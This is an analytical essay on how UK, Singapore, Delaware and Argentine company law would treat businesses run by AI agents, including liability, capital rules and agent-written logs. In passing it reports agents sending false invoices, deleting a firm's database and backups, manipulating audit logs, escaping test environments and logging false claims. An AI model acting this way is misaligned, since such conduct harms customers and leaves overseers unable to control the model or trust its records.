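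Until recently, a name on the UK company register might not have belonged to a real person. The UK made identity checks compulsory on 18 November 2025. New directors must now prove who they are before taking up the post, usually online with a passport or driving licence, and people with significant control must also verify their identity. Each person receives a personal code to use for every company role. A year later, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90% of live companies had complied. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports 12.18 million verified appointments, about 86% of those due.

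For automated companies, the most important change is that a company can't register until its directors have verified their identities. LoPucki worried about a program that could form an unlimited number of companies. In the UK, such a program would now need a real person's cooperation or a way past the identity check. But Company Record's *The UK's Missing Director Cap* notes that verification doesn't limit how many posts one person can hold, so an agent could presumably reuse one willing nominee's code many times.

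Verification makes it easier to find all of that nominee's companies, because the registrar can link them to a single identity. Companies House (2025) hopes this will expose criminal networks and people already under a ban. Verification wouldn't have stopped Taylor from taking the job, since nothing suggests he used a false name. The checks also initially excluded corporate directors and corporate members of LLPs, which were to be included later.

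The penalties so far have been small. In September 2026 a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307 in the first identity verification cases brought by the Insolvency Service, the agency that investigates company misconduct. The largest fine went to Marc Dillon, who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue as a director (Insolvency Service, *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, 2026). His case is a useful precedent for boards on which one human is supposed to monitor the others. However, according to Brodies' *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026), a failure to verify doesn't invalidate anything the director or the company has done.

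Singapore regulates nominees more directly. Its residence rule helps create demand for them, because a foreign founder who knows nobody in Singapore has to hire a local director. Under laws that took effect in June 2025, a person may act as a nominee director by way of business only if a registered corporate service provider arranges the appointment, and the provider must first satisfy itself that the person is fit and proper. Companies must also tell the registrar which directors are nominees, which is public, and whom they act for, which only the authorities can see.

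This corrects the fault in the British register that HMRC describes, but it may not work well for a company run by software. Singapore defines a nominee as a director who is accustomed or obliged to follow the wishes of another *person*, whereas a director who signs whatever an AI agent produces is following a program. A court might treat the agent's instructions as those of the founder who set it up, in which case the director would have to report her. If she has left and nobody can change the agent's goals, it is unclear whether the director counts as a nominee.

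### What a named human is worth

A human-director rule provides accountability but doesn't guarantee control or oversight. A customer can serve court papers on the director, a regulator can demand answers, and a court can impose a fine or a ban. None of the general company rules described here requires a company to appoint someone who understands the software, has the password to stop it, or makes any of the company's decisions. Ownership rules add little when ownership is widely spread or the "owner" on file is a senior manager.

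The best argument for these rules is that accountability can produce the other two. A director who expects to be punished for an agent's fraud has good reason to ask for its records and an off switch before accepting the post. Whether this happens depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of incurring it. Taylor received at most £667 per company. If one appointment in a hundred led to punishment, the punishment would have to cost a nominee about £67,000 to outweigh a fee of that size. Fines of £80 to £307 are far too low, and a ban from directing companies would matter little to a nominee who never really directed any.

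If nominee directors faced prison or personal liability for a company's debts, honest people would refuse the posts or charge much more for them. Caps on how many directorships one person can hold also raise fees, because each nominee can collect fewer of them. But higher fees don't help a director know what to watch for or give him the power to act on it, which is why financial regulators attach defined duties to the executives they name.

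## Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company Act

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AIC would be a legal person with a single owner, and its manager would have to be an AI agent. British law, by contrast, requires every company to have a human director. The draft is dated 2 June 2026, and no legislator had introduced it by late November.

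AICs could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state suspends some of its rules for the participants it approves. Chapter 80 of the draft sets up the trial, and Chapter 81 sets up the company. The two chapters differ on whether a human can own an AIC.

### Where the draft requires a human

The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes decisions and acts towards predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". It creates these roles around the agent:

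| Role | Who can fill it | What the role involves |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Only an AI agent | Runs the business |
| Member | A human or a Delaware entity under Chapter 81, but only an entity during the trial | Owns the AIC, funds it and chooses its agent |
| Member representative | A human | Acts for the member and receives legal papers |
| Point of contact | A human | Deals with the committee that supervises the trial |
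| Registered agent | A firm with at least one human generally in its Delaware office | Accepts legal papers for the AIC |

Chapter 80 admits only "entities" to the trial, which it defines to exclude individuals, and each approved entity becomes the sole member of its own AIC. A founder who wanted an AIC would first have to form a Delaware company, which would already give her limited liability. Chapter 81 permits human owners, but that would matter only if the state kept the AIC after the trial. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez hopes it will if the agents prove beneficial, according to Spotlight Delaware.

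No human has to own the company that owns the AIC. An AIC can't own another AIC, but an ordinary Delaware LLC can, and that LLC could belong to another company. It could even be one of two LLCs that own each other, as in Bayern's arrangement, if Delaware's courts accept such pairs. The committee could refuse an applicant like that, since it can demand any information and must check that the applicant understands what it is testing. But the draft doesn't require the committee to look for a human owner. It also doesn't require anyone's consent if the owners of an approved company later sell it.

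The draft does block Bayern's simpler version, in which the founder resigns and leaves an LLC with no members. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change that.

One person could be both member representative and point of contact for any number of AICs. Neither post requires a stake in the business, knowledge of the software or the password to stop it. The representative accepts the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, and the applicant must disclose the contact's criminal convictions and regulatory penalties. However, the draft doesn't penalize either of them for what the agent does. Customers might not learn their names, because the AIC's public certificate of formation identifies the member, which is another company, and may not include the representative.

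Under Delaware's draft Act, an AIC without an AI agent must get a new one within 30 days, and the member has to run the business in the meantime. If the company misses the deadline, a court can dissolve it. This is almost the reverse of Britain's rule, under which the government can order a company to appoint a human director.

### What takes the human's place

In place of a human manager, the draft relies on capital, a written limit on the business, signed records, a way to shut the agent down and a presumption about what the agent knew.

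To deal with the problem of the guilty mind, section 81-103 would have a court presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. The court would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. If an AIC's agent sent out false invoices, as a model did in Bottleneck Labs' trial, the court would start by presuming that the agent knew it had done no work and intended the recipients to pay.

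This presumption of knowledge is very wide, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive an enormous number of facts, probably including the 1958 ban on onion contracts that Anthropic's shopkeeping agents overlooked. The draft doesn't specify what evidence would rebut the presumptions, and the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) calls their practical effect uncertain. The presumptions would make it easier to win money from the company, but neither extends to the member or its representative, so they wouldn't make it easier to convict a human.

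The written limit is the "statement of purpose" that each AIC must file, a reasonably detailed description of its business. Suppose an AIC that sells phone chargers to shops starts trading in medicines. The member is liable if it allowed this when it knew or should have known that medicines were outside the statement. The member therefore has a reason to watch what kind of business the agent does, but less reason to watch how well the agent does it, because selling chargers that catch fire would still be within the statement.

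Each applicant must also swear that it is technically and operationally able to terminate its agent. The Secretary of State, or someone she designates, can suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it is breaking the law, harming the state's residents or exceeding its approved plan. Creditors and the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC.

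The draft does not require a named human to be able to shut the AI down, though, and an order may come too late. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* describes an agent that in April 2026 took nine seconds to delete the entire production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software firm.

In return for accepting these conditions, the member gets the same limited liability under Section 81-303 as the owner of an ordinary LLC. Unlike with an ordinary LLC, a claimant also can't hold the member liable solely because the AIC was the member's instrument or agent, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted. Creditors use arguments like these when they ask a court to disregard a company and hold its owners liable. Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in April 2026 that nobody knows when or why such a request might succeed. A rule based on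 capital would be worth something to a cautious investor.

The member loses the shield if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft's definition of "willful" covers a violator who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct, which is closer to carelessness than the ordinary meaning of the word. The member also remains liable for its own conduct under other laws, so a company that negligently configured an agent could still have to pay for its negligence.

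### Capital in place of a person

An AIC is adequately capitalized if it meets five conditions. Three of them call for judgement: the company must be able to continue as a going concern, have sufficient capital for its business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. The other two are arithmetic. Let *A* be the company's total assets and *M* the minimum capital amount. Let *L* be its liabilities, including contingent ones, which it will owe only if something happens, such as losing a lawsuit. The company needs

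*A* > *L* + *M*

and it must hold at least *M* in cash or in securities that it can readily turn into cash.

The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set *M*. Suppose she chooses $250,000. An AIC with assets of $400,000 and debts of $100,000 passes the first calculation, since its assets are more than its debts plus *M*, which total $350,000. If $260,000 of its assets is cash, it passes the second too.

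Then one of its chargers burns down a building, and the building's owner claims $3 million. If the AIC counts the claim in full, its liabilities rise to $3.1 million, and it needs assets of more than $3.35 million. It has $400,000, so it is $2.95 million short. The draft doesn't specify how to value a disputed claim. If the AIC's accountant gave the claim a 10% chance of success and counted it at $300,000, the AIC would be $250,000 short.

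Minimum capital reduces the judgment-proof problem. The company in the warehouse example would spend at most $100 on preventing a fire because it had so little to lose. This AIC has $300,000 left after its debts, so at the same 1% risk it would spend up to $3,000, which is still less than the $10,000 the precaution is worth to everyone combined.

A fixed minimum also doesn't vary with risk. An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked the draft's principal author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and added that he didn't think a company would do it. The Secretary of State could presumably set higher minimums for riskier businesses, but she isn't required to. Fasken raises the possibility of compulsory insurance or a guarantee from the parent company. The draft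 allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it.

The condition that capital be "sufficient" for the business might fill part of this gap. After the fire, the building's owner could argue that $400,000 was never enough for a company selling electrical goods, whatever minimum the state had set. If a court agreed, the member would lose the protection that depends on adequate capital. This rule is better for victims than a bare minimum, but it brings back much of the unpredictability that the capital test might have removed.

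### Whether the duty to add capital undoes the shield

The member must fund the AIC at the start, and section 81-402 requires it to contribute more "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under section 81-403, the member owes any missing contribution to the AIC, and creditors can enforce that debt on the AIC's behalf.

Read literally, these two sections would remove most of the liability shield. The owner of the burnt building wouldn't need to prove that the member was responsible for the fire. She could demand that the member cover the $2.95 million shortfall her claim had created in the AIC, then collect her damages from the AIC. A member with enough money would therefore pay almost the whole claim.

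The member has a good reply under section 81-303, which provides that a member isn't liable for the AIC's debts, directly or indirectly, "by way of contribution or otherwise". The member could argue that the duty to add capital covers ordinary trading losses, and that making it pay a $3 million claim through the AIC is the indirect liability that the section forbids. The building's owner would answer that she is enforcing the member's own debt to the AIC. Both readings are plausible, but a court might prefer the member's because the owner's leaves members with so little protection from liability.

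Read literally, the draft Act might also let the member reclaim the capital it adds. An AIC must reimburse its member for sums that the member incurs in legal proceedings because it is a member, and the exceptions don't mention the duty to add capital. If the member paid in $2.95 million and then claimed it back, the AIC would owe another $2.95 million and be short of capital again. A court would probably avoid this, perhaps by treating the failure to add capital as a breach of the member's duty of care, which is one of the exceptions.

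The member might also escape by dissolving the AIC, which it can do at any time. A dissolved company has no future as a going concern, so the member could argue that its duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalized had ended. Section 81-604 would also help the member by limiting what people with late or disputed claims can recover from it after dissolution to the amount the AIC has paid it since dissolving.

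Even if the courts adopted the literal reading, the duty would be worth only as much as the member could pay. During the trial every member is an entity, usually with limited liability of its own. An applicant must prove when it applies that it is adequately capitalized, but the draft doesn't require it to stay that way. A large technology company could set up a small subsidiary, give it enough money to qualify, and make it the member. When the $3 million claim arrived, the subsidiary would have little left to contribute, and the building's owner would have to persuade a court to disregard the subsidiary and hold its parent liable.

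*Alternative Entities* (Jenkins 2026) reports that the legal scholar Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection, and her doubt seems reasonable. The draft is probably too generous to an owner with a thinly capitalized subsidiary and too uncertain for one with substantial assets. The drafters could fix much of this by stating whether creditors' claims trigger the duty to add capital and requiring the member to remain solvent or carry insurance.

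### Logs that the agent writes itself

An AIC's agent must document each of its actions in a signed record, and an electronic mark counts as a signature. The member must keep the records for at least two years after it leaves the trial and show them to the state on request. Two years may be too short, because after an AIC dissolves, some claimants have three years from the published notice to sue.

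State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee that produced the draft, said an attorney would review the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The 2 June text doesn't require this, so unless the committee adds such a rule, nobody has to read the logs until an official asks for them. Fasken also describes limits encoded in the agent, which would have to check each planned action against them, but the text doesn't contain these.

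A more basic problem is that the agent writes the evidence officials would use to judge it. Fasken points to recent reports of agents that ignored instructions and manipulated records and audit logs. An agent can also keep bad records without being deceptive. The agent in Anthropic's Project Vend claimed to have signed a contract in person at a cartoon family's address, and a log it wrote that day might have been complete and signed but still false.

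Logs can still be useful when someone else can check them, as *Time* magazine did with those behind the dismissal at Andon Labs' San Francisco shop. Chapter 80 would help, because it defines a record to include everything an agent receives as input or creates as output. An inspector could compare the agent's account of a sale with the messages it exchanged and with the bank's and the customer's records.

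But the draft doesn't require the member to store any of this where the agent can't alter it. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database also deleted the backups. A separate system could copy each message and payment, as it happens, to storage the agent can't access. This would cost little compared with $250,000 of capital, and it would make the logs much better evidence of what the model did, though not of why it did it.

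### The sponsors' case

The proposal draws on "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", a 2023 essay in *Science* by Daniel Gervais and John Nay. Nay founded Norm Ai, a start-up that sells AI compliance software. Like Bayern in 2014, the two found that several states' laws do not clearly bar software from running a company by itself. In a popular article, Gervais and Nay (2023) wrote that an AI should be subject to at least all the laws that bind a human.

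The same article suggested that courts could order an AI-run LLC to pay damages or stop doing something. Gervais and Nay expected an agent responsible for the company's insurance to have an incentive to learn the law and comply. This holds only if the agent tries to protect the company's money and can recognize risks to it. Trials of AI-run shops have so far given mixed evidence, at best, that agents do this.

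In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, published in *Fortune*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support the draft and argue that banning companies run by agents is unlikely to work. They expect the business to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach if no American state gives such companies a legal form. An AIC would at least have a name, assets and a registered agent, so a creditor would know whom to sue. They also note that the corporation was controversial when it was new.

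Some of this is persuasive. A victim is better off suing an AIC with $250,000 than an anonymous program with a bitcoin wallet. Argentina also has a bill for automated companies, so founders might plausibly go abroad. But the people who would put up capital, apply to a committee and submit to audits are probably not the people who would otherwise hide. The draft would not stop anyone from forming Bayern's pair of LLCs instead, which costs less and requires no log.

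Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, gives a different reason. He told its members that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already lets AI agents use its stock trading platforms, and that nobody is clearly accountable when such transactions go wrong. His example is a weak argument for a new kind of company, since customers can sue Morgan Stanley itself.

Money is part of the motive. Taxes and fees on the more than 2 million companies registered in Delaware bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so it would take 20,000 of them to raise 1% of that $2 billion. A permanent and popular form of company might reach that number, but a small trial won't.

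### Critics and replies

WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". It also quotes Patibanda-Sanchez, who replied that the state is trying to define where liability lands, not to shield anyone from it. Her account is hard to reconcile with that of Zeberkiewicz, who told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive for companies to take part.

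Some evidence also supports Hoffman's doubt about demand. Applicants can ask for exemptions from Delaware rules and licensing requirements, though not from criminal or consumer protection law. The agency that enforces a rule can refuse to grant an exemption from it. When Spotlight Delaware asked which rules applicants might want to escape, neither Callahan nor his colleague Allan Kyle could name one.

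Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the *Financial Times* that the most likely result is "an overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed reason behind it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. He conceded that Delaware might be seeking legal certainty for businesses that use agents. State Representative Frank Burns expects the shield to encourage the use of riskier models. Economic theory supports Burns's prediction if the member can limit its losses to the minimum capital, but supports it much less if creditors can make a wealthy member add more.

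The draft's supporters reply that the trial limits who can get hurt. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, so Andon Market, which sells mugs to passers-by, wouldn't qualify. The AIC must tell each counterparty beforehand that the AIC is part of a temporary trial, that Delaware doesn't endorse it and that its owner has a liability shield. A business that knows this can ask for a guarantee or buy elsewhere. A family living above the shop that stocks the chargers gets no warning and can't bargain. The application form includes a question about risks to such people, but the draft provides no fund or insurance for them beyond the AIC's capital and whatever the member has to add.

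Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the state has no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-run companies could cause. He hopes the committee will keep dangerous applicants out but sees no assurance that it will. The committee's ten voting members would include the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and two people with experience of AI, so a lack of time is a bigger worry than a lack of expertise. The Secretary of State's office would have ten business days to review an application and consult other agencies. The committee would normally decide within 30 days of filing, and nobody could appeal its decision to a court.

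Recent incidents have made some legislators more cautious. State Senator Stephanie Hansen praised the sandbox in 2025 for "putting Delaware ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. In September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments, she told WHYY that the news gave her "a lot of pause". Callahan replied that those sandboxes were sealed computer systems, whereas Delaware's is a set of legal rules. He is right, but the legal rules depend on the member being able to stop its agent and trust its records, and the incidents are evidence about whether it can do either. Norm Ai's own executives concede in a background paper that agents' behaviour "may not be fully predictable".

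Other objections concern who wrote the draft. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the trial promoted it with the founder whose firm helped design it. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee, appoint two of its other members and set the minimum capital. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September.

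Griffith says that her subcommittee worked separately from the Secretary of State and wasn't looking for vendors, but the separation doesn't seem to have been complete. According to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's annual report (2025), Patibanda-Sanchez briefed the subcommittee on the work of a group she had formed to design the sandbox, and the subcommittee planned to turn those ideas into draft legislation.

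James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House oversight committee, raised several of these complaints in a letter to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October. He was concerned that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also warned of regulatory capture, in which businesses shape rules to keep out competitors. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, he requested documents from January 2025 onwards, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. Meyer questioned the timing, five days before an election. Zeberkiewicz's law firm said that practising lawyers have always helped to write Delaware's company statutes.

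The secrecy would continue under the draft, and Meyer's complaint about the timing doesn't address it. Applications, reports and other records that participants give the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The state could share these records with other regulators, and the committee would have to publish a final report, but journalists and potential victims couldn't inspect the file on a particular AIC. When the project began, Callahan promised that agents would be tested with "regulators, and the public, involved from the start", according to Government Technology.

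### Where the bill stands

Griffith told Delaware Public Media that the state's AI Commission still had questions about the draft at the end of October and hadn't sent it to the governor or the legislature. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it. The legislature returns in January 2027. The bill imposes a tax, so it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house, and a fairly small group of doubters could block it.

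Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer will lose his chairmanship in January and his inquiry may not last. It is unclear whether Delaware gave him the documents. The incoming Democratic chairs have also promised a good deal of AI oversight, and Burns fears that Congress could eventually take company law away from the states altogether.

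If Delaware enacted the draft in June 2027, the trial would open by December of that year. Each participant would have up to 24 months to finish its test, and the Act would expire in June 2030 unless the legislature extended it.

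## Argentina's bill for automated companies

Argentina's government wants to replace the country's 1972 company law with one that would recognize companies that operate without staff. Its bill would let anyone form an AI-run company, whereas Delaware's draft confines such companies to a supervised trial. The bill began as the *Ley General de Sociedades*, a May 2026 draft by the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, the office of President Javier Milei. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, took a 277-article version to the Senate in June. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

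### A company that needs no staff

Article 14 covers a company of any type that does business through "autonomous algorithmic systems or artificial intelligence agents" and needs no employees or human resources for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its articles of association and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same definition from the bill that reached the Senate.

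The article's only rule on liability is that the company answers with its own assets for harm its systems cause. This stops a company from disowning what its agent did, but companies normally answer with their own assets anyway. The May draft also lets owners set the capital at any figure, whereas Delaware's draft sets a minimum. If the phone-charger company burns down a $1 million warehouse, the warehouse's owner still can't collect more than the company has unless she can hold somebody behind the company liable.

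Article 3 gives her some chance of that. It lets a court hold owners or controllers liable if they used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and she wouldn't have to prove that they intended fraud. Courts must use this power sparingly, though. If the company has directors (the draft calls them administrators), she could also sue them for carelessness.

### Whether an AI agent could be a director

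Under article 88 of the May draft, a company is run by "one or more human or legal persons", and an AI agent is neither. A company can serve as a director, but article 92 requires it to appoint one human to do the job permanently, and it shares liability for what that human does. A company with a single director and no internal auditor must also name a substitute, so the death of the charger company's only director shouldn't leave the agent running the company alone.

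Article 102 lets directors use AI to run operations or make decisions. They remain liable, and they must configure the system and supervise its results. The plainest reading is that software may make every decision as long as a human is the director.

That human's liability is moderate. Under article 101, directors pay only for harm they cause through fault or intent, and they don't guarantee the company's debts. A director who tested the agent properly and reviewed its sales every week would probably owe nothing if a charger caught fire anyway. The same article imposes a director's duties on anyone who habitually manages the company without being a director, which could include a founder who keeps rewriting the agent's instructions.

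Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires' computer science institute nevertheless read the Senate bill as allowing boards made up of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*. If the Senate bill kept the draft's articles on directors, their reading has to rely on other parts of the text, some of which support it. Article 2 turns the law's rules into defaults that a company's articles of association can replace. It also requires courts to read mandatory rules narrowly and treat doubtful cases as defaults. A simplified stock company (SAS) has even more freedom, because article 248 applies the general rules to it, including article 88, only where its owners haven't agreed otherwise.

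If the founders of an SAS wrote into its articles that an AI agent would be its only director, the registrar would have 24 hours to check the formalities, and article 2 would forbid it from restricting anything the law allows. The founders would still have to explain how something that isn't a person can hold an office, owe duties and be sued for breaching them. A court would probably strike out the clause. But the draft leaves the point arguable, and a sentence making article 88 mandatory for every type of company would settle it.

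### The separate form for DAOs

The bill also creates a type of company for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), ventures governed by blockchain code and token holders' votes. Article 260 requires a DAO to have at least one human legal representative, who acts for it when a human is needed. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* contrasts this with the original rules for automated companies, which don't specifically require a human.

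However, a representative is not a director, so the code can run the DAO while the human signs the papers. Representatives are liable only for intentional harm, abuse of their powers, or a breach of the law, the DAO's rules or their instructions. A representative who carelessly signed whatever the code produced might therefore not be liable. The promoter who sets up the DAO is liable for the debts of forming it until it is registered.

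The draft is stricter about who owns a DAO. The code must ensure that only members with verified identities can hold tokens, and the registry can cancel a DAO whose code doesn't. If the members change the code to remove the check, the DAO dissolves once they register the change. Investigators should therefore be able to identify who profited from a DAO, but they may find that nobody was responsible for overseeing it. They would also need a court order to examine any code that the DAO protects as a trade secret.

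### Milei, Harari and the threat of prison

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to companies of this kind on the ground that deterrence needs someone who can be jailed. Milei answers that the authorities already fine companies, take their assets and dissolve them, all without jailing a company. Harari's objection needs these premises:

1. The law prevents serious crime largely by threatening whoever makes the decisions.
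2. Prison does much of this work, and penalties on a company can't replace it.
3. In an automated company, software makes the decisions, and there is nobody else to imprison.

Milei replies that prison can be replaced. He is right that companies respond to fines, but they do so because their owners lose money and their managers can lose bonuses, jobs and reputations. An automated company may well have owners, so a fine can still affect how carefully they set up the agent. The effect depends on how much they have at stake.

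Let *G* be the gain from a fraud, *q* the chance of getting caught, *F* the fine and *A* the assets left in the company when the authorities arrive. If the company is the only target, the fraud pays its owner whenever

*G* > *q* × min(*F*, *A*)

Suppose an agent collects $200,000 by sending false invoices, and the owner withdraws the money as it comes in, leaving $10,000 in the company. If the chance of getting caught is 30%, the expected penalty is at most $3,000, even if the fine is set at $5 million. Dissolving the company adds little, because the owner can run the same agent in a new one. If the company held $5 million, the expected penalty would be $1.5 million, far more than the fraud brought in. Milei's answer therefore works only for companies with enough money to lose.

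If the owner also risks a personal punishment that she would pay *S* to avoid, deterring her requires *q* × (min(*F*, *A*) + *S*) to exceed *G*, so *S* must be more than about $657,000. Most people would probably pay more than that to avoid prison, but probably not to avoid a short ban from running companies. A court might instead use article 3 to recover the money she withdrew. That would help Milei's case, but only if the court could find her and she hadn't spent the money.

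The threat also has to reach the manager, who decides whether anyone reads the agent's logs. A fine on the company falls on its owners, who may never see what the agent does. The Buenos Aires researchers warn that responsible humans who are too far removed from the consequences may have an incentive to cut back on supervision. Holding a manager personally liable counters this more directly than imposing losses on shareholders.

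Milei's government doesn't seem to rely on corporate penalties alone either. One of its current bills targets companies that exploit resources around the Falkland Islands without permission from Argentina, which claims the islands. Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) reports that the bill would punish their directors, shareholders, partners and suppliers with up to 20 years in prison, on top of economic sanctions. A plausible reason is that such companies keep few assets where Argentina can seize them. A thinly funded automated company would also have few assets to seize.

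The weakest part of Harari's case is the premise that there is nobody else to imprison. An owner who tells an agent to send false invoices commits fraud, just as she would if she sent them herself. The May draft also gives automated companies human directors, at least by default. A crime that nobody ordered is a harder case, such as the invoices that a model sent on its own initiative in Bottleneck Labs' trial. The police could find people to arrest in such a case, but fraud generally requires intent, and article 101 makes careless directors liable for damages rather than imprisonment.

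A judge and a prosecutor told senators that nobody can be held responsible without an identifiable human, according to Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas*. The kind of deterrence Harari wants requires an identifiable human, but the law would also have to define what that human did wrong, for example by making it an offence to recklessly fail to supervise an agent.

### Bullrich's amendment

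Sturzenegger defended the bill in committee on 24 June, arguing that there was no reason to think companies without humans would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) describes a letter from critics of the bill. According to the letter, Sturzenegger also called the bill an "experiment" and admitted that Argentine company law had no comparable precedent. Article 14 imposes hardly any more regulation on autonomous companies than on traditional ones, although the letter reports that Emiliano Kargieman, who spoke in favour of autonomous companies, told the committee that they need more.

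The bill then stalled until the ruling party revived it on 11 August. Company lawyers disagreed about it when the committee resumed its hearings. El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports that Carlos Molina Sandoval expected the bill to resolve disputes between owners faster and more cheaply, while Eduardo Favier Dubois asked the Senate to reject it and update the existing law. Argentina's main industrial association wanted automated companies and DAOs removed from the bill.

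In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need humans responsible for them. According to El Cronista, senators from allied parties had set the condition that using AI must not let anyone hide behind a program or the company's own assets. Sturzenegger reportedly agreed to the change and helped write it.

The amendment's value depends on its new wording, which doesn't seem to have been published. The humans must be "identifiable", but it is unclear whether they would have to live in Argentina or be able to stop the agent, and what they would be liable for. If they had only the limited liability of a DAO's representative, a careless nominee would risk little. The May draft already bans front men among a company's owners and makes them liable without limit for its debts. The Senate could extend that rule to people who lend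 their names as directors.

More than 30 Argentine organizations went further in their September letter to Bullrich, asking her to delete article 14 and the DAO section. They also wanted article 102 to require documented human authorization before a company takes any significant action through AI. According to Infobae, they complained that the government had rejected all 17 minimum conditions that speakers proposed at the first hearing.

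The government has meanwhile introduced other parts of the reform without Congress. According to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026), a resolution from the companies registry lets a company use an electronic address as its seat, pursue unrelated lines of business and take cryptocurrency as capital. These changes make it easier to run a company without an office or a bank deposit, but Ámbito doesn't list automated companies among them.

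The companies bill isn't among the 11 subjects the government listed for Congress's extraordinary session, which runs from 1 to 31 December. Both chambers can take up only the listed subjects, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira, el gobierno convocó* (2026). Unless the government adds the bill, the Senate can't pass it before 2027.

### The rival bill in the lower house

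The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a competing bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), would modernize the 1972 law instead of replacing it. One of its guiding principles is that every company must have at least one responsible, identifiable human domiciled in Argentina.

An automated company would also have to appoint a human compliance officer domiciled in Argentina. The officer would answer for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's obligations to the tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for 30 days, directors and owners who consented to or tolerated the vacancy would lose their limited liability for obligations that arise during it.

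Suppose the charger company's compliance officer resigns on 1 March and the warehouse burns down on 10 March. If the company appoints a successor by the end of the month, its owners keep their limited liability. If it doesn't, those who tolerated the vacancy apparently owe the warehouse's owner the full $1 million, because the fire happened while the post was empty. This liability is a much stronger incentive than Britain's fines for having no human director, and it falls on people who can fill the post.

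The bill does not, however, require the officer to understand the software or have the power to stop it. It also leaves unclear whether "answering for" the company's taxes means paying them personally. If it does, a competent person would want a large salary for the risk, and a founder might prefer someone with no savings, who has little to lose and can't pay anyone. A company that enters its critical AI systems in a voluntary register gets a presumption that its officer was diligent, which seems generous for merely registering.

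Other parts of the bill don't depend on the officer. Automated companies above a size or risk level set by regulation would need insurance for harm to third parties, which would compensate the warehouse's owner better than an officer with no money could. Every automated company would have to keep records that let investigators reconstruct its important decisions. Companies would have to identify anyone who holds more than 10% of the capital or votes, well below the usual 25%. If a DAO operates anonymously with no human contact, the people who governed it in practice or profited from it would be liable without limit. Some US courts have been willing to consider such liability without a special statute.

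### When a company counts as automated

Under article 14 as the government wrote it, the label "automated" does little more than lengthen a company's name. Bullrich's amendment would attach a duty to the label, which would give founders a reason to avoid it. The simplest way to do so is to hire somebody. If an AI agent makes every decision at the charger company but a student packs boxes for four hours a week, the company needs a human for its ordinary operation and probably falls outside the definition. Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, where people worked at the counter, would probably fall outside it too.

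A sham job might not be enough, because the test is whether the company *needs* human labour. A court could ignore a student employed only to water a plant. But a packer does real work and costs much less than a director who risks personal liability.

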